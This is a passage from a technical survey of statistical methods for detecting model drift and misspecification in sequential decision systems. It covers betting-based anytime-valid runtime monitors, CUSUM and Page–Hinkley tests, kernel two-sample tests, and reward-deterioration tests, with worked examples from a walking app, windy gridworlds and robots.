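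This separates mood from drift only because mood resets every morning. In a one-year log, a state that lasts for months, such as loss of interest in the app, can look exactly like drift. Whether the loss will reverse then matters more than whether it is called a hidden state, because old data remain useful if people regain interest after a break but not if the loss is permanent. To learn whether it reverses, the company would need a log that includes people returning after a break, or knowledge from another app.

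### When a passed test means little

Failing to reject the null hypothesis is weak evidence that nothing has changed when there are few data. Suppose the walking rate after prompts drops from 60% to 50%, and an analyst has 50 prompted hours from before the drop and 50 from after. A standard test at the 5% level detects the change only about 17% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 385 prompted hours on each side. With 50 hours on each side, even if both samples had walking rates of 60%, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from −19 to +19 percentage points. Reporting this interval is more useful than reporting that the app "passed", because a reviewer can compare the interval with the largest drop that would be acceptable for the decision.

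Frequent reviews increase the risk of false alarms. If a company runs an independent test at the 5% level every month, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%, even if nothing changes. Tests designed for continuous monitoring can control the overall false-alarm probability.

More data from the old policy won't reveal a change in situations that the policy never reaches. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call a change dormant if the current policy would produce the same distribution of data with or without it. For example, a robot may have a weak motor in a joint that its current task doesn't use. The log then contains no information about the fault, even if it was there throughout the logging period. Similarly, no test on the HeartSteps log could detect a change in how people respond to messages while moving about, because the app never sent them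 any at those times.

Missing information can also be almost undetectable under one policy and important under another. Mysore hid the velocities in a simulated pole-balancing task, so the positions alone no longer determined what would happen next. The violation score was 0.002 on data from a random policy, which would suggest that nothing was missing, but 0.42 on data from a trained policy. The trained policy's task score was only 43 out of 500, and adding the two previous observations restored it to 500. Mysore suggests that the trained policy stays in a narrow range of situations where velocity matters more. Data from a randomized behaviour policy can therefore pass a Markov check that data from the target policy would fail.

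The remedy is to try the missing actions on purpose. Nguyen and Huynh's method sends short test signals to a robot's motors and compares the responses with those expected from a fault. This lets it locate the fault and estimate how much strength the motor has left before anyone knows the robot's next task. For each possible task, it computes a lower bound on performance and switches to a fallback policy if the bound is too low. The guarantee assumes that at most one motor has changed and that the model of possible faults is correct. *DARLING* (2026) also schedules forced probes and uses separate change detectors for different situations and actions.

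In a health app, probing means sending some prompts that the current policy would not send, which may annoy people or put them at risk. It can also take a long time. If the company allowed a test prompt at one in 100 moments when people are already moving, it would need about 38,500 such moments before a change and as many after it to detect a drop from 60% to 50% with 80% power. The app should not send test prompts while someone is driving, so the data can't be used to evaluate a policy that would send prompts then.

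## Monitors that compare a running system with its model

A monthly test will eventually raise a false alarm, and a change can go unnoticed between tests. A runtime monitor instead checks the model after every observation, so it has to limit false alarms over its entire run. Several recent monitors do this by betting play money against the model's predictions. Each monitor starts with one unit, bets at every step, and raises an alarm once it has won enough.

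### Fair bets and the wealth process

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys the theory behind this method. If a forecaster's probabilities are correct, nobody can reliably make money by betting against them at the odds they imply, so large winnings are evidence that the probabilities are wrong. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to models of running systems.

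Before each step, the monitor fixes a payoff $e(x)\ge 0$ for every possible next observation $x$. The bet is fair if its expected payoff under the model is at most 1. The monitor stakes all its money each time, so after $t$ steps its wealth is

$$W_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}e_i(X_i),\qquad W_0=1,$$

where $X_i$ is the observation at step $i$. A payoff of 1 for every outcome amounts to not betting. The alarm goes off when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a false-alarm limit of 5%.

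To see why this limit holds for the whole run, suppose that the model is correct and that the monitor stops betting if its wealth ever reaches 20. Fair bets cannot raise expected wealth, so the expected wealth at any time $t$ is at most 1. But every run that has reached 20 by then still holds at least 20. The share of such runs can therefore be at most one in 20. The same limit applies at every $t$, however large, which gives Ville's inequality:

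$$\Pr\left(\sup_{t\ge 0}W_t\ge \frac1\alpha\right)\le\alpha.$$

The argument holds no matter how often anyone checks the wealth or how the monitor chooses its bets, as long as each bet is fair and is chosen using only past data. The monitor can therefore learn better bets as data arrive.

### Why the model should be a set

A model fitted to a finite log is almost never exactly right. If the true walking rate after a prompt is 0.61 and the model has 0.60, a good monitor will eventually raise an alarm about a difference that may not matter to anyone. Kurečka and colleagues therefore use a robust model, which assigns to each history $h$ a set $\mathcal U(h)$ of plausible distributions for the next observation. A bet is fair only if

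$$\mathbb E_{x\sim p}[e(x)]\le 1\quad\text{for every } p\in\mathcal U(h).$$

An alarm is then evidence against every system in the set. If an analyst has already computed a policy's worst-case value over a set of systems, it makes sense to monitor that set, because the bound is no longer guaranteed once the deployed system leaves it.

The robust model allows the true system to use any distribution in the set at each step and to change its choice with the history, so the false-alarm limit still holds if the system drifts inside the set. Kurečka and colleagues also prove a result for the case where each set is a convex polytope, such as one defined by an interval for each probability. In that case, for any monitor with a valid false-alarm limit, there is a betting monitor that raises its alarm no later on any history the model allows.

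The theory extends to POMDPs if the model predicts the next observation instead of the next state. In the walking app, this means predicting walks, which can be checked, because mood is hidden. For a person who starts the day receptive and gets a prompt every hour, the model gives a walking probability of 0.6 in the first hour and 0.4 in the second. In the third hour, it gives 0.38 if the person walked in the second hour and 0.35 if not, because not walking is evidence of weariness. The monitor bets against these probabilities without knowing the person's mood.

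When the model gives an interval for a probability that depends on the hidden state, its predictions are intervals too. If a receptive person's probability of walking after a prompt can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, the prediction for the second hour ranges from 0.35 to 0.45. Later predictions are harder to compute because each system the model allows implies different beliefs about the person's mood. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) shows that in a related problem, the number of beliefs to track can grow exponentially. Kurečka and colleagues cover POMDPs only in a remark, and all their experiments use systems with observed states.

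### An agent on a windy line

The running example is an agent on a line of cells that tries to move one cell left or right at each step. In the basic model, the move succeeds with probability 0.75, and otherwise the agent slips one cell the other way. The robust model allows any success probability from 0.65 to 0.85. In the real system, wind adds 0.2 to the probability of moving right, so attempts to move right succeed with probability 0.95 and attempts to move left succeed with probability 0.55.

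Suppose that the agent always tries to move right. A bet that pays 1.1 if it succeeds and 0.4 if it slips is fair, because its largest expected payoff under the model is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. Wealth multiplies from step to step, so the speed of detection depends on the average change in its logarithm. In the real system, this growth rate is

$$0.95\ln 1.1+0.05\ln 0.4\approx 0.045.$$

The alarm needs a log-wealth of $\ln 20\approx 3.0$, which takes about 67 steps.

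A high expected payoff isn't enough for detection. A bet that pays 1/0.85 for a success and nothing for a slip is also fair, and it returns 1.12 on average in the real system. But the first slip, usually within a few dozen steps, permanently reduces the monitor's wealth to zero.

The fastest-growing bet divides the true probability of each outcome by its probability under the distribution in the set that is closest to the truth in KL divergence. Here it multiplies the bettor's wealth by 0.95/0.85 ≈ 1.12 after a success and by 0.05/0.15 ≈ 0.33 after a slip, and the wealth reaches 20 in about 59 steps. If the model allowed only 0.75, the best bet would need about 21 steps. Allowing an error of 0.1 in either direction therefore nearly triples the time to detection.

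### What the bets depend on

In practice, the monitor doesn't know the true probabilities and has to learn what to bet on. Kurečka and colleagues compare several designs on a line of 13 cells, with an agent that tries to move left 90% of the time:

| Monitor | What its bets depend on | Steps to alarm, best fixed parameter | Steps to alarm, while learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the true probabilities | Everything relevant | 130 | no learning needed |
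| Coordinate features | Predicted probabilities and position on the line | 175 | 350 |
| Scoring rule | Predicted probabilities only | 650 | 1,200 |
| Transition by transition | Current cell, action and next cell | not given | 2,100 |

Even the monitor that is given the true success rates needs 130 steps, because the agent mostly tries to go left, and a success rate of 0.55 is harder to distinguish from the allowed 0.65 than 0.95 is from 0.85.

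The method of betting on each transition comes from *Sequential One-Sided Hypothesis Testing of Markov Chains* (Fields, Javidi and Shekhar, 2025). The test estimates the transition probabilities from the data so far, then divides the estimated probability of each new outcome by its probability under a known model. It can eventually detect any difference from the model in the transitions that the system keeps using. But on the line, the monitor has to learn 26 success probabilities, one for each combination of cell and action, even though the wind is the same in every cell.

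Sethi, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data*, developed a version that tests a whole set of models. They prove that its average detection time is the shortest possible in the limit as $\alpha$ goes to zero. But at $\alpha=0.05$, Kurečka and colleagues found that it was slower than a Fields test they had adapted to sets of models, and that it raised no alarms in their gridworld experiments. They used the adapted Fields test in their main comparisons.

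Scoring-rule monitors instead combine evidence from all cells. A scoring rule grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score, for example, sums the squared differences between each outcome's predicted probability and its actual value, which is 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not. If the model predicts two outcomes with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, the score is 0.125 when the likelier one occurs and 1.125 when the other does. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval for the model's average expected score so far that is valid at all times simultaneously. This measures how well the model predicts but does not itself test whether the model is true. Kurečka and colleagues turned the same statistics into fair bets.

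On the line, the less likely outcome occurs in 41% of steps, while the robust model allows at most 35%. Betting on that outcome therefore makes money, and the monitor has few parameters to learn. But the score doesn't record whether the agent ended up to the left or right, so the monitor can't use the wind's constant direction. The best possible bet based only on predicted probabilities would need about 380 steps.

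Henzinger and colleagues also offer a score that weights some transitions more than others. This is useful when a safety argument relies on the system never leaving a certain group of states, because an unexpected exit then matters more than an ordinary bad prediction. Another version compares two models, and it often identified the better one after a few hundred observations. All these scores are averages, so they respond slowly to late changes. If 1,000 bad predictions follow 9,000 good ones, an equally weighted average moves by only a tenth of the difference between the average scores of the two groups.

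Kurečka and colleagues' own design describes each possible next observation $x$ by a list of features $\varphi_x$, such as its predicted probability and its coordinate. A parameter vector $\theta$ turns these features into a weight, $\exp(\varphi_x\theta)$, and a further calculation turns the weights into a fair bet. To learn $\theta$, the monitor divides its starting money equally among 300 randomly chosen values of $\theta$, bets separately with each, and adds up the resulting wealth. Values that predict the system well soon account for most of the money.

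With an ideal mixture over all values of $\theta$, the log-wealth is lower than that of the best single value by an amount that grows only logarithmically with time. This loss is negligible when $\alpha$ is extremely small and the alarm needs a great deal of evidence, but it is substantial at $\alpha=0.05$. On the line, learning $\theta$ doubles the time to alarm from 175 to 350 steps, so it uses about as much evidence as the alarm itself requires.

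### When prediction errors cancel

If the agent chooses left and right equally often, the scoring-rule monitor can't detect the wind. The agent slips on 45% of its attempts to go left and 5% of its attempts to go right, which averages to the 25% that the basic model predicts, so the expected Brier score is 0.375 with or without the wind.

More data can't help, because every bet that depends only on the predicted probabilities combines the two directions. The success probabilities for left and right both lie outside the allowed range, and a monitor that distinguishes the two directions could detect this. Whether a scoring-rule monitor works can depend on the policy. It can detect the same wind when the agent tries to go left 90% of the time, but not when the agent chooses its direction by tossing a coin.

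### Results from 925 cases

Kurečka and colleagues tested the monitors on 23 simulated environments. Eighteen were Markov chains from a standard benchmark suite, and the researchers put nine kinds of error into the models of these chains. The other five were gridworlds with a wind that the model left out. The team tested each model both as an exact prediction and with four margins of error. This gave 925 cases, including those with a correct model, each with 300 runs of 10,000 steps.

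In the 148 cases where the true system matched the model or lay inside its set, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. To compare detection, the researchers used the 210,221 runs in which a monitor given the true probabilities raised an alarm. The mixture with general features missed 5.0% of these runs, the scoring-rule monitor 15.8%, and the transition-by-transition monitor 21.5%. The mixture raised an alarm earlier than the scoring-rule monitor in 35.3% of runs and later in 11.6%, and most of the rest were ties.

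These miss rates exclude the hardest runs, which made up about a tenth of all runs with a wrong model. In those runs, even the monitor that was given the true model raised no alarm within 10,000 steps.

Features made the biggest difference in the gridworlds, where adding coordinates to the mixture nearly doubled the number of runs in which it detected drift. The coordinate version detected drift in 3.0 times as many runs as the scoring-rule monitor and 5.6 times as many as the transition-by-transition monitor. However, a steady wind is the kind of change that coordinates describe best, and they would probably have helped much less if each cell had drifted in its own way. Transition-by-transition betting was competitive mainly in systems that were small or kept returning to the same states.

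### Changes that start late

In all these experiments, the model was wrong from the first step, so they tested for misspecification and not for drift. Drift takes longer to detect if the monitor has already lost wealth. On the windy line, the bet multiplies wealth by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure, so it loses an average of 0.158 in log-wealth per step while the success rate is still 0.75. If the wind starts after 100 steps, the monitor first has to recover these losses, and the alarm takes about 420 further steps, compared with 67 when the wind is present from the start. A monitor that learns may lose less, because it can stop betting while its estimates lie inside the allowed set.

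*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) solves this by keeping some of the starting money in reserve. In one of its schemes, the monitor starts a new set of bets at regular intervals and gives the $j$th set a share $6/(\pi^2j^2)$ of the original unit. These shares add up to 1, so the false-alarm limit still holds for the whole run. The hundredth set gets only 0.00006 units, so with the same bet on the windy line it would need about 284 steps to bring the total to 20. That is still far fewer than a monitor without a reserve would need after thousands of steps of losses.

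Another solution is to limit how often false alarms occur instead of the probability that one ever occurs. In *E-detectors* (2022), Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo start a new bet with fresh money at every step and combine the results, for example by adding them up. With an alarm threshold of 10,000, the average time to a false alarm is at least 10,000 steps. A bet that starts when the wind does would reach this threshold in about 206 steps, no matter when the wind starts. If the designer instead limits the probability of any false alarm over the entire run, the detection delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) develops detectors for both kinds of limit.

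### Changes too small to detect in time

Some changes take a long time to detect whatever the monitor bets on. For independent observations, no test with false-alarm probability $\alpha$ that is certain to detect the change eventually can have an average detection time below

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)},$$

where $q$ is the true distribution and $p$ the model's. Sethi and colleagues prove a similar bound for Markov chains. It averages the divergence over states according to how often the system visits them, and subtracts a correction that doesn't depend on $\alpha$. For a set of models, $p$ is the member of the set that is hardest to distinguish from the truth.

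If the model gives an event a probability of 0.50, the bound at $\alpha=0.05$ is:

| True probability | KL divergence | Average steps to detection, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.0201 | 150 |
| 0.55 | 0.0050 | 600 |
| 0.52 | 0.00080 | 3,700 |
| 0.51 | 0.00020 | 15,000 |

Halving the size of a small shift makes detection take about four times as long. For one user of an app that makes 12 decisions a day, 15,000 steps is more than three years. Combining data from 100 users would reduce this to less than two weeks, but only if the change affects all of them in the same way. These figures also assume that the monitor uses the best bet from the start.

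A shift in a probability from 0.50 to 0.51 can have a large effect within a single run, because small changes add up over a long horizon. Suppose a counter starts at 50 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. The policy succeeds if the counter reaches 100 before it reaches 0. With equal probabilities, it succeeds half of the time. If the probability of moving down rises to 0.51, the success rate falls to 12%. The average run then lasts about 1,900 steps, so even the best monitor would need data from about eight runs to detect the change.

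### Why an alarm is not a verdict on the policy's value

A monitor tests predictions, while OPE estimates a policy's value, and either can change without the other. If moods in the walking app start changing a tenth as often, a good monitor will eventually detect this in the pattern of walks, even though the target policy's long-run value stays the same. Drift can also increase the policy's value. If the agent's goal is at the right end of the windy line, the wind that triggers the alarm helps the agent reach it.

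The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence about value. Suppose that the robust model allows a receptive person's walking rate after a prompt to lie between 0.5 and 0.7. The target policy's two-hour value could then be anywhere from 0.82 to 1.07 walks while the system stays within the model's set. A safety case that uses this monitor should therefore rely on the lowest value, 0.82, not on the 0.944 for a rate of 0.6.

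Betting doesn't help detect the dormant changes that Nguyen and Huynh describe, which affect only situations that the current policy never reaches. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm limit would have at most a 5% chance of raising an alarm about one, even if it ran forever. The value of a new policy that does reach those situations may have changed before anyone deploys it.

Monitoring the condition that a guarantee uses, instead of the whole model, can make alarms more relevant. Giacobbe and colleagues do this for supermartingale certificates. A certificate is a function of the system's state, and a proof of safety or eventual success may require the function's expected value to fall by a certain amount at each step. In their example, a robot starts 10 units from its target and at each step moves 0.01 forward or slips 0.01 back. The model gives a slip probability of 1/4. The certificate is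 the distance to the target, which should fall by 0.005 per step on average.

A slope between positions 3 and 7 may make slips more likely than the model predicts. The monitor scores each slip 3/4 and each forward step −1/4, so the average score is zero if the model is right. It bets a fraction $\lambda$ of its wealth on each score, which multiplies its wealth by $1+\lambda\times\text{score}$. If the scores are positive on average, a suitable $\lambda$ makes the wealth grow.

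Even this alarm doesn't prove that the guarantee has failed. Suppose the slip probability rises to 0.35 at the steepest point. The robot then advances by an average of 0.003 per step there, less than the 0.005 the certificate requires. But it still makes progress everywhere and reaches the target with probability 1. The certificate is a sufficient condition for success, not a necessary one, so the robot can succeed even when the certificate no longer holds.

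Giacobbe and colleagues tested three ways of choosing the stake from past scores: weighting all stored scores equally, favouring recent ones, or favouring those from nearby states. The table shows how many of 50 runs raised an alarm in each of six simulated settings where the certificate failed.

| System and change | Share of steps that violate the condition | Equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby states |
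|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Feedback controller weakened by 5% | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Feedback controller weakened by 20% | 100% | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In the building and the tanks, the condition fails in some regions but holds on average along the run. A monitor that combines all regions therefore has little to detect, as does the scoring-rule monitor when the agent goes left and right equally often. Separating the regions helps only if the system spends enough time in those where the condition fails. With the slightly weakened controller, every step violates the condition, but all three monitors missed most of the runs because the violation was small compared with the random variation.

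### Monitors that estimate present risk

Some runtime monitors instead use a model to estimate how much danger the system is in now. Junges and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is about to land while a maintenance vehicle moves near the runway. The aircraft can't observe the vehicle's position exactly, so the monitor combines noisy sensor readings with a model of the vehicle and the sensor to estimate the risk of a collision, and raises an alarm if the risk is too high. It does not check the model against the running system.

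*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning an interval hidden Markov model from simulated runs of the system. This model gives a range for each transition probability instead of a single number. The monitor reports the highest risk under any probabilities within these ranges. If the true system's probabilities are within the ranges, the reported risk is at least as high as the best possible estimate from the same observations. During learning, the method checks whether the model's risk estimates are precise enough and, if not, refines the model with more simulated runs. After deployment, however, the monitor doesn't test whether the real system is still within the ranges.

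*Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) also relies on a given model. It shows how to learn a compact monitor that flags dangerous sequences of observations and how to prove the monitor correct for that model, in some cases for $10^{22}$ possible sequences. The proof doesn't cover a system that has drifted from the model.

Suppose a vehicle is on the runway in 10% of landings and stays where it is during the approach. According to the model, the sensor misses a vehicle 5% of the time, wrongly reporting "clear", and correctly reports "clear" 95% of the time when the runway is empty. After two independent "clear" readings, the risk monitor calculates a 0.03% probability that a vehicle is there. If dirt on the lens has raised the miss rate to 50%, the true probability is 3%, about a hundred times as high. A cautious monitor that allows for miss rates of up to 10% would report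 0.12%, which is still far too low.

A betting monitor could test the sensor model at the same time. With the dirty lens, the first reading of each landing is "clear" 90.5% of the time instead of the predicted 86%. Using the best bet against the original model, the monitor would take about 320 landings on average to raise an alarm. Until then, the risk monitor would still rate the runway as much safer than it is.

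## Monitors that watch rewards and inputs

Most of the betting monitors described so far use a model that gives probabilities for the next observation, but many deployed systems have no such model. Other detectors need only a stream of numbers, such as daily rewards or hourly step counts, and a record of how that stream behaves when nothing is wrong. They are simple to build, but most assume independent observations, which sequential decisions rarely produce.

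### Cumulative sums

Suppose the company launches the target policy and records the average number of walks per hour each day. It expects 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.04 from day to day, so one poor day means little. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) detector adds up small shortfalls. After each day's average $x_t$, it computes

$$U_t=\max\bigl(0,\;U_{t-1}+\mu_0-x_t-K\bigr),\qquad U_0=0,$$

and raises an alarm when $U_t$ exceeds a threshold $H$. Here $\mu_0$ is the expected average, and the allowance $K$ stops ordinary fluctuations from accumulating. In quality control, as Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) explain in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, $K$ is half the smallest shift worth detecting quickly, and $H$ sets the average time to a false alarm.

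With $K=0.02$ and $H=0.12$, a run in which the true average drops by 0.04 on day 5 might look like this:

| Day | Walks per hour | Shortfall minus allowance | $U_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.39 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.15 (alarm) |

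No single day is more than two standard deviations below 0.35, but the days together trigger the alarm. If the daily averages are independent and normally distributed, a standard approximation gives one false alarm about every 119 days and an average delay of about 6 days in detecting this drop. Raising the threshold to 0.20 lengthens these times to about 940 days and 10 days.

Machine-learning researchers usually call this detector the Page–Hinkley test. The version in *NOMAD* (2025) keeps a running total of deviations and raises an alarm when the total rises too far above its lowest value so far. Franck and colleagues point out that this is the same calculation in another form. The practical difference is that drift-detection papers mostly use the average of all observations so far, including the current one, as the baseline instead of $\mu_0$.

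A moving baseline can hide an early change. Suppose walks drop by 0.05 on the sixth day and stay lower. The running average then falls too. Without noise, $U_t$ peaks at about 0.065 and then declines, so it never reaches the alarm threshold of 0.12. With a fixed baseline, the alarm would come on the fifth day of the drop.

Both versions test only for a change in the mean, and only in one direction. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, recommends a second trigger for the other direction and warns that high variance can cause false alarms or missed changes. Detecting rises as well as drops is useful because a sudden rise in reward can mean that a sensor has started to overcount.

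### Comparing windows of inputs

Inputs often arrive long before rewards do, and a two-sample test can check whether old and new inputs come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of readings below each value $x$ in the two windows:

$$D=\max_x\,\bigl|F_{\text{old}}(x)-F_{\text{new}}(x)\bigr|.$$

If 30% of last month's hours had fewer than 100 steps and 50% of this month's did, $D$ is at least 0.2. With 200 independent readings in each window, a test at the 5% level rejects when $D$ exceeds about 0.136. Unlike a cumulative sum, this test also responds to a change in spread or shape that leaves the mean unchanged.

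It handles one variable at a time, however. Suppose people used to spend mornings at the office and evenings at home, and now do the opposite. The share of hours at home is still one half, and so is the share of mornings, so separate tests find nothing. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole situations, using a function $k$ that measures how similar two of them are:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb E\,k(X,X')+\mathbb E\,k(Y,Y')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(X,Y),$$

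where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the old distribution and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the new one. If $k$ is 1 for identical situations and 0 otherwise, two old situations match half of the time, two new ones match half of the time, and an old one never matches a new one. The squared discrepancy is therefore 1, while it would be 0 if nothing had changed. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) notes that a suitable $k$ also makes the method work on strings and graphs.

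Neither test measures the policy's value. The inputs may look the same as before even if people start to ignore prompts, and more rain may change the inputs without making the policy any worse.

### What dependence does to the error rates

The usual thresholds for all these detectors assume independent observations. In the app, weariness lasts from one hour to the next, so neighbouring observations partly repeat the same information. Suppose each hourly reading has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous one, and the correlation fades geometrically. The average of a long window then has 19 times the variance that independent readings would give. If a test at a nominal 5% level compares two such averages and assumes independence, it signals a change about 65% of the time even when nothing has changed.

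*Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) reports the same problem with a Page–Hinkley test on a correlated stream, where testing every sample raised about ten times too many alarms. It addressed this by averaging the samples in blocks of 100 and tuning the threshold on 20 separate drift-free traces. MMD tests often set their threshold by shuffling the data, but *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* (2014) explains that shuffling a time series destroys the dependence between its samples and leads to too many false positives. It instead uses random multipliers that are correlated over time.

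Another approach is to leave gaps between samples. *A Kernel Two-sample Test for Dynamical Systems* (2020) proposes waiting until the correlation is negligible, and *Multimodal Multi-User Surface Recognition with the Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2023) lengthens the gap until an independence test no longer detects dependence. The required gap depends on the mixing time. If moods have a mixing time of 50 hours, waiting three mixing times leaves about 29 usable readings a year from one person who uses the app for 12 hours a day. *Kernel Two-Sample and Independence Tests for Non-Stationary Random Processes* (Laumann, von Kügelgen and Barahona, 2020) instead treats each complete time series as one observation. This allows any pattern within a series, but it requires many independent series, such as the records of different people.

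Smoothing a noisy stream before testing it makes its values more dependent on one another. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two simulated agents for 40,000 episodes and changed the task halfway through. They ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on a sliding window of returns (the total reward from each episode). When they first averaged each return with the seven before it, the detector raised about 300 alarms before the task changed. On raw returns it raised almost none, but it detected each of the two kinds of change in only one of three runs.

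Their settings explain much of this. The test compared the ten latest values with earlier ones and required $D$ above 0.92, so the two groups had to be almost completely separate. Raw returns are too noisy to separate that clearly, while smoothed returns change slowly, so ten in a row are often all above or all below the earlier ones. The paper's own detector, which tests the variability of the smoothed returns, raised about 8 to 11 alarms before the change and detected it after about 250 episodes. Some of the early alarms may reflect real changes, because the agents were still learning.

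### Falling rewards within episodes

Using only the total reward from each episode avoids the problem of dependence between rewards within an episode, but it can discard most of the information. Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, keep the reward at every step. Their test monitors an agent with a fixed policy and assumes that episodes are independent and follow one distribution until something changes. Rewards within an episode may depend on each other in any way.

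From reference episodes recorded before deployment, they estimate the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which contains each step's variance and describes how steps vary together. For a list of rewards $X$, the test statistic is

$$s=\mathbf 1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}X,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a list of ones. An unusually low $s$ triggers the alarm. If the steps are uncorrelated, each reward's weight is simply one over its variance.

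Suppose an episode has two uncorrelated steps with variances of 1 and 100, and drift lowers both expected rewards by the same amount. In a plain total, noise from the second step hides the drop in the first. The weighted sum gives the second step a hundredth of the first step's weight and needs about one twenty-fifth as many episodes for the same power. Greenberg and Mannor prove that this weighting is optimal if rewards are jointly normal and drift lowers all of them equally. Without normality, the weighted sum is still at least as powerful as the plain mean when the test uses many episodes. A second version, for drift that affects only part of an episode, adds up the steps that look worst after the same transformation.

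The test runs 10 to 40 times per episode, so it needs a threshold that allows for repetition. The bootstrap for this, BFAR, works as follows:

1. Draw whole episodes at random from the reference data and join them into a long artificial record, which preserves the dependence within episodes.
2. Run every test at every point where it would run in deployment, and keep the smallest p-value.
3. Repeat this many times, and set the threshold so that only 5% of the artificial records have a smaller p-value.

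The 5% limit covers only a stretch of 30 or 50 episodes, depending on the task, so false alarms still accumulate over a long deployment. A betting monitor's limit covers the entire deployment.

Greenberg and Mannor tested the method on three simulated control tasks: balancing a pendulum, making a two-dimensional cheetah run, and making a humanoid walk. The false alarm rate stayed close to 5%. When they increased the penalty for the agent's movements, their tests detected the change in every run, usually within a few episodes. It was rarely detected by the plain mean, a CUSUM test or Hotelling's test, which is a standard test for a change in several averages at once. In the pendulum task, where the variance of some steps was up to 100,000 times that of others, the plain mean missed even a tripling of the penalty. In some cheetah scenarios, the standard tests did better with 100 steps than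 with ten full episodes of 1,000 steps each, because the later steps mostly added noise.

The weights can also be misleading. With a longer pendulum, some rewards fell but the most heavily weighted ones rose slightly, and the basic test failed. A combination of the plain mean, Hotelling's test and the partial-drift version was robust in all scenarios. With a shorter pendulum, the weighted test raised alarms even when the total reward increased.

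The method also needs a good reference set. The main experiments used 3,000 to 10,000 episodes, although 300 gave reasonable results for the cheetah.

### Comparing the paths that agents take

A change in transitions may alter an agent's path before it alters the reward. Lee and Shim (2025), in *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, write each episode as a sequence of visited states and compare sequences using ten measures. One of these, the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. If the usual path is A, B, C, D and the agent goes A, B, E, C, D, the distance is 1.

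Lee and Shim used a 25-cell maze in which moves went in the intended direction 80% of the time. They added random noise to the transition probabilities, generated 1,000 episodes, and measured each path's distance from the best path. They used a t-test to compare the average distance with and without the noise. Across four noise levels and ten measures, the test detected 37 of 40 changes when the policy was deterministic and 32 of 40 when it was random.

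The distances don't measure how large the drift is. At the second noise level, the average Levenshtein distance was 2.19, lower than the 2.65 without drift. The p-values are also too small, because the method compares several overlapping parts of each path and counts them as separate observations. The reported averages and p-values imply roughly 6,600 observations from 1,000 episodes. Each measure raised no false alarms in ten checks, but a measure with a true false-alarm rate of 15% would do the same about 20% of the time.

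A second experiment, on simulated pole balancing, changed gravity in seven small steps. Two of the measures detected all seven changes, while the basic Levenshtein distance detected three. However, a new policy was trained for each level of gravity, so the paths may have differed because of the policy rather than gravity itself. Edit distances don't need rewards, so they are useful when outcomes arrive late, but the policy must stay the same during the comparison.

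### The cost of testing again and again

Companies often compare a recent window of observations with a baseline every time a new one arrives. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this practice on streams from language-model evaluation, in which one language model (the judge) scores the answers of another. Li had the judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of 200 answers that people had already rated, to check whether the judge itself had changed. Each condition had 60 streams of 240 such scores, either for an assistant's responses or for summaries.

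Li compared a rolling z-test at the 5% level, a Page–Hinkley test with a threshold tuned on 60 separate streams without drift, and a betting monitor. The subtle change was a new version of the judge that scored at most 0.07 higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Detector | False alarms, responses | False alarms, summaries | Subtle change detected, responses | Subtle change detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
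| Rolling z-test | 75% | 67% | 73% | 83% |
| Calibrated Page–Hinkley | 8% | 3% | 8% | 40% |
| Betting monitor | 3% | 3% | 97% | 83% |

The rolling test raises alarms almost as often without drift as with it, so its alarms are weak evidence of drift. In the streams with a change, 16 of 60 alarms for responses and 10 of 60 for summaries came before the change. The Page–Hinkley test kept its false alarms under control, but on responses it detected the subtle change no more often than it raised false alarms. It detected a larger, artificial change in every stream. These rates would differ for an app or a robot, but any detector that repeats a fixed-level test without correction will raise too many false alarms.

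### Checking the evaluation after launch

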